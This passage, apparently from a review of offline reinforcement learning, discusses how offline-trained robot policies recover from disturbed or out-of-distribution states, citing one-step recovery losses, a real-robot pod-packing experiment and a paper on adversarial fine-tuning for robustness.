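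All four losses also evaluate only one step ahead. From a state far outside the data, no single action leads back, so a loss that compares the next state with recorded ones gives every action a similarly poor score. This should affect DASP less because it rewards any move towards denser regions, but its density estimate is extrapolated there. Looking several steps ahead would require the model to chain predictions in the region where it has the least data. These policies also do not adapt when a recovery attempt fails, whereas NEUBAY's agent can change its behaviour during the episode.

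A real-robot experiment suggests that recovery depends mostly on whether the new situation resembles the training data. *FlowDPG* (2026) tested a policy, trained offline, on a task in which a robot puts pods into a case, with 50 trials for each kind of disturbance. The policy recovered reasonably well when someone undid a completed stage, for instance by putting a pod back on the tray, because the scene then looked like the start of that stage. It did worst when someone reshuffled the tray while the robot was reaching for it, which never happened in the demonstrations. Further training on the real robot improved recovery from every disturbance, most of all this one. The policy had no recovery term of the kind above, so the experiment doesn't show how much one would have helped.

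*Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (2025) argues, more pessimistically, that offline data cannot show whether a policy would withstand a disturbance, because recorded datasets seldom contain disturbed actions and their outcomes. Conservative training may even favour fragile actions. OSR's results under random actions show that offline training can give some robustness, at least to short disturbances, but measuring it took a simulator, which someone with only the recorded data would not have.
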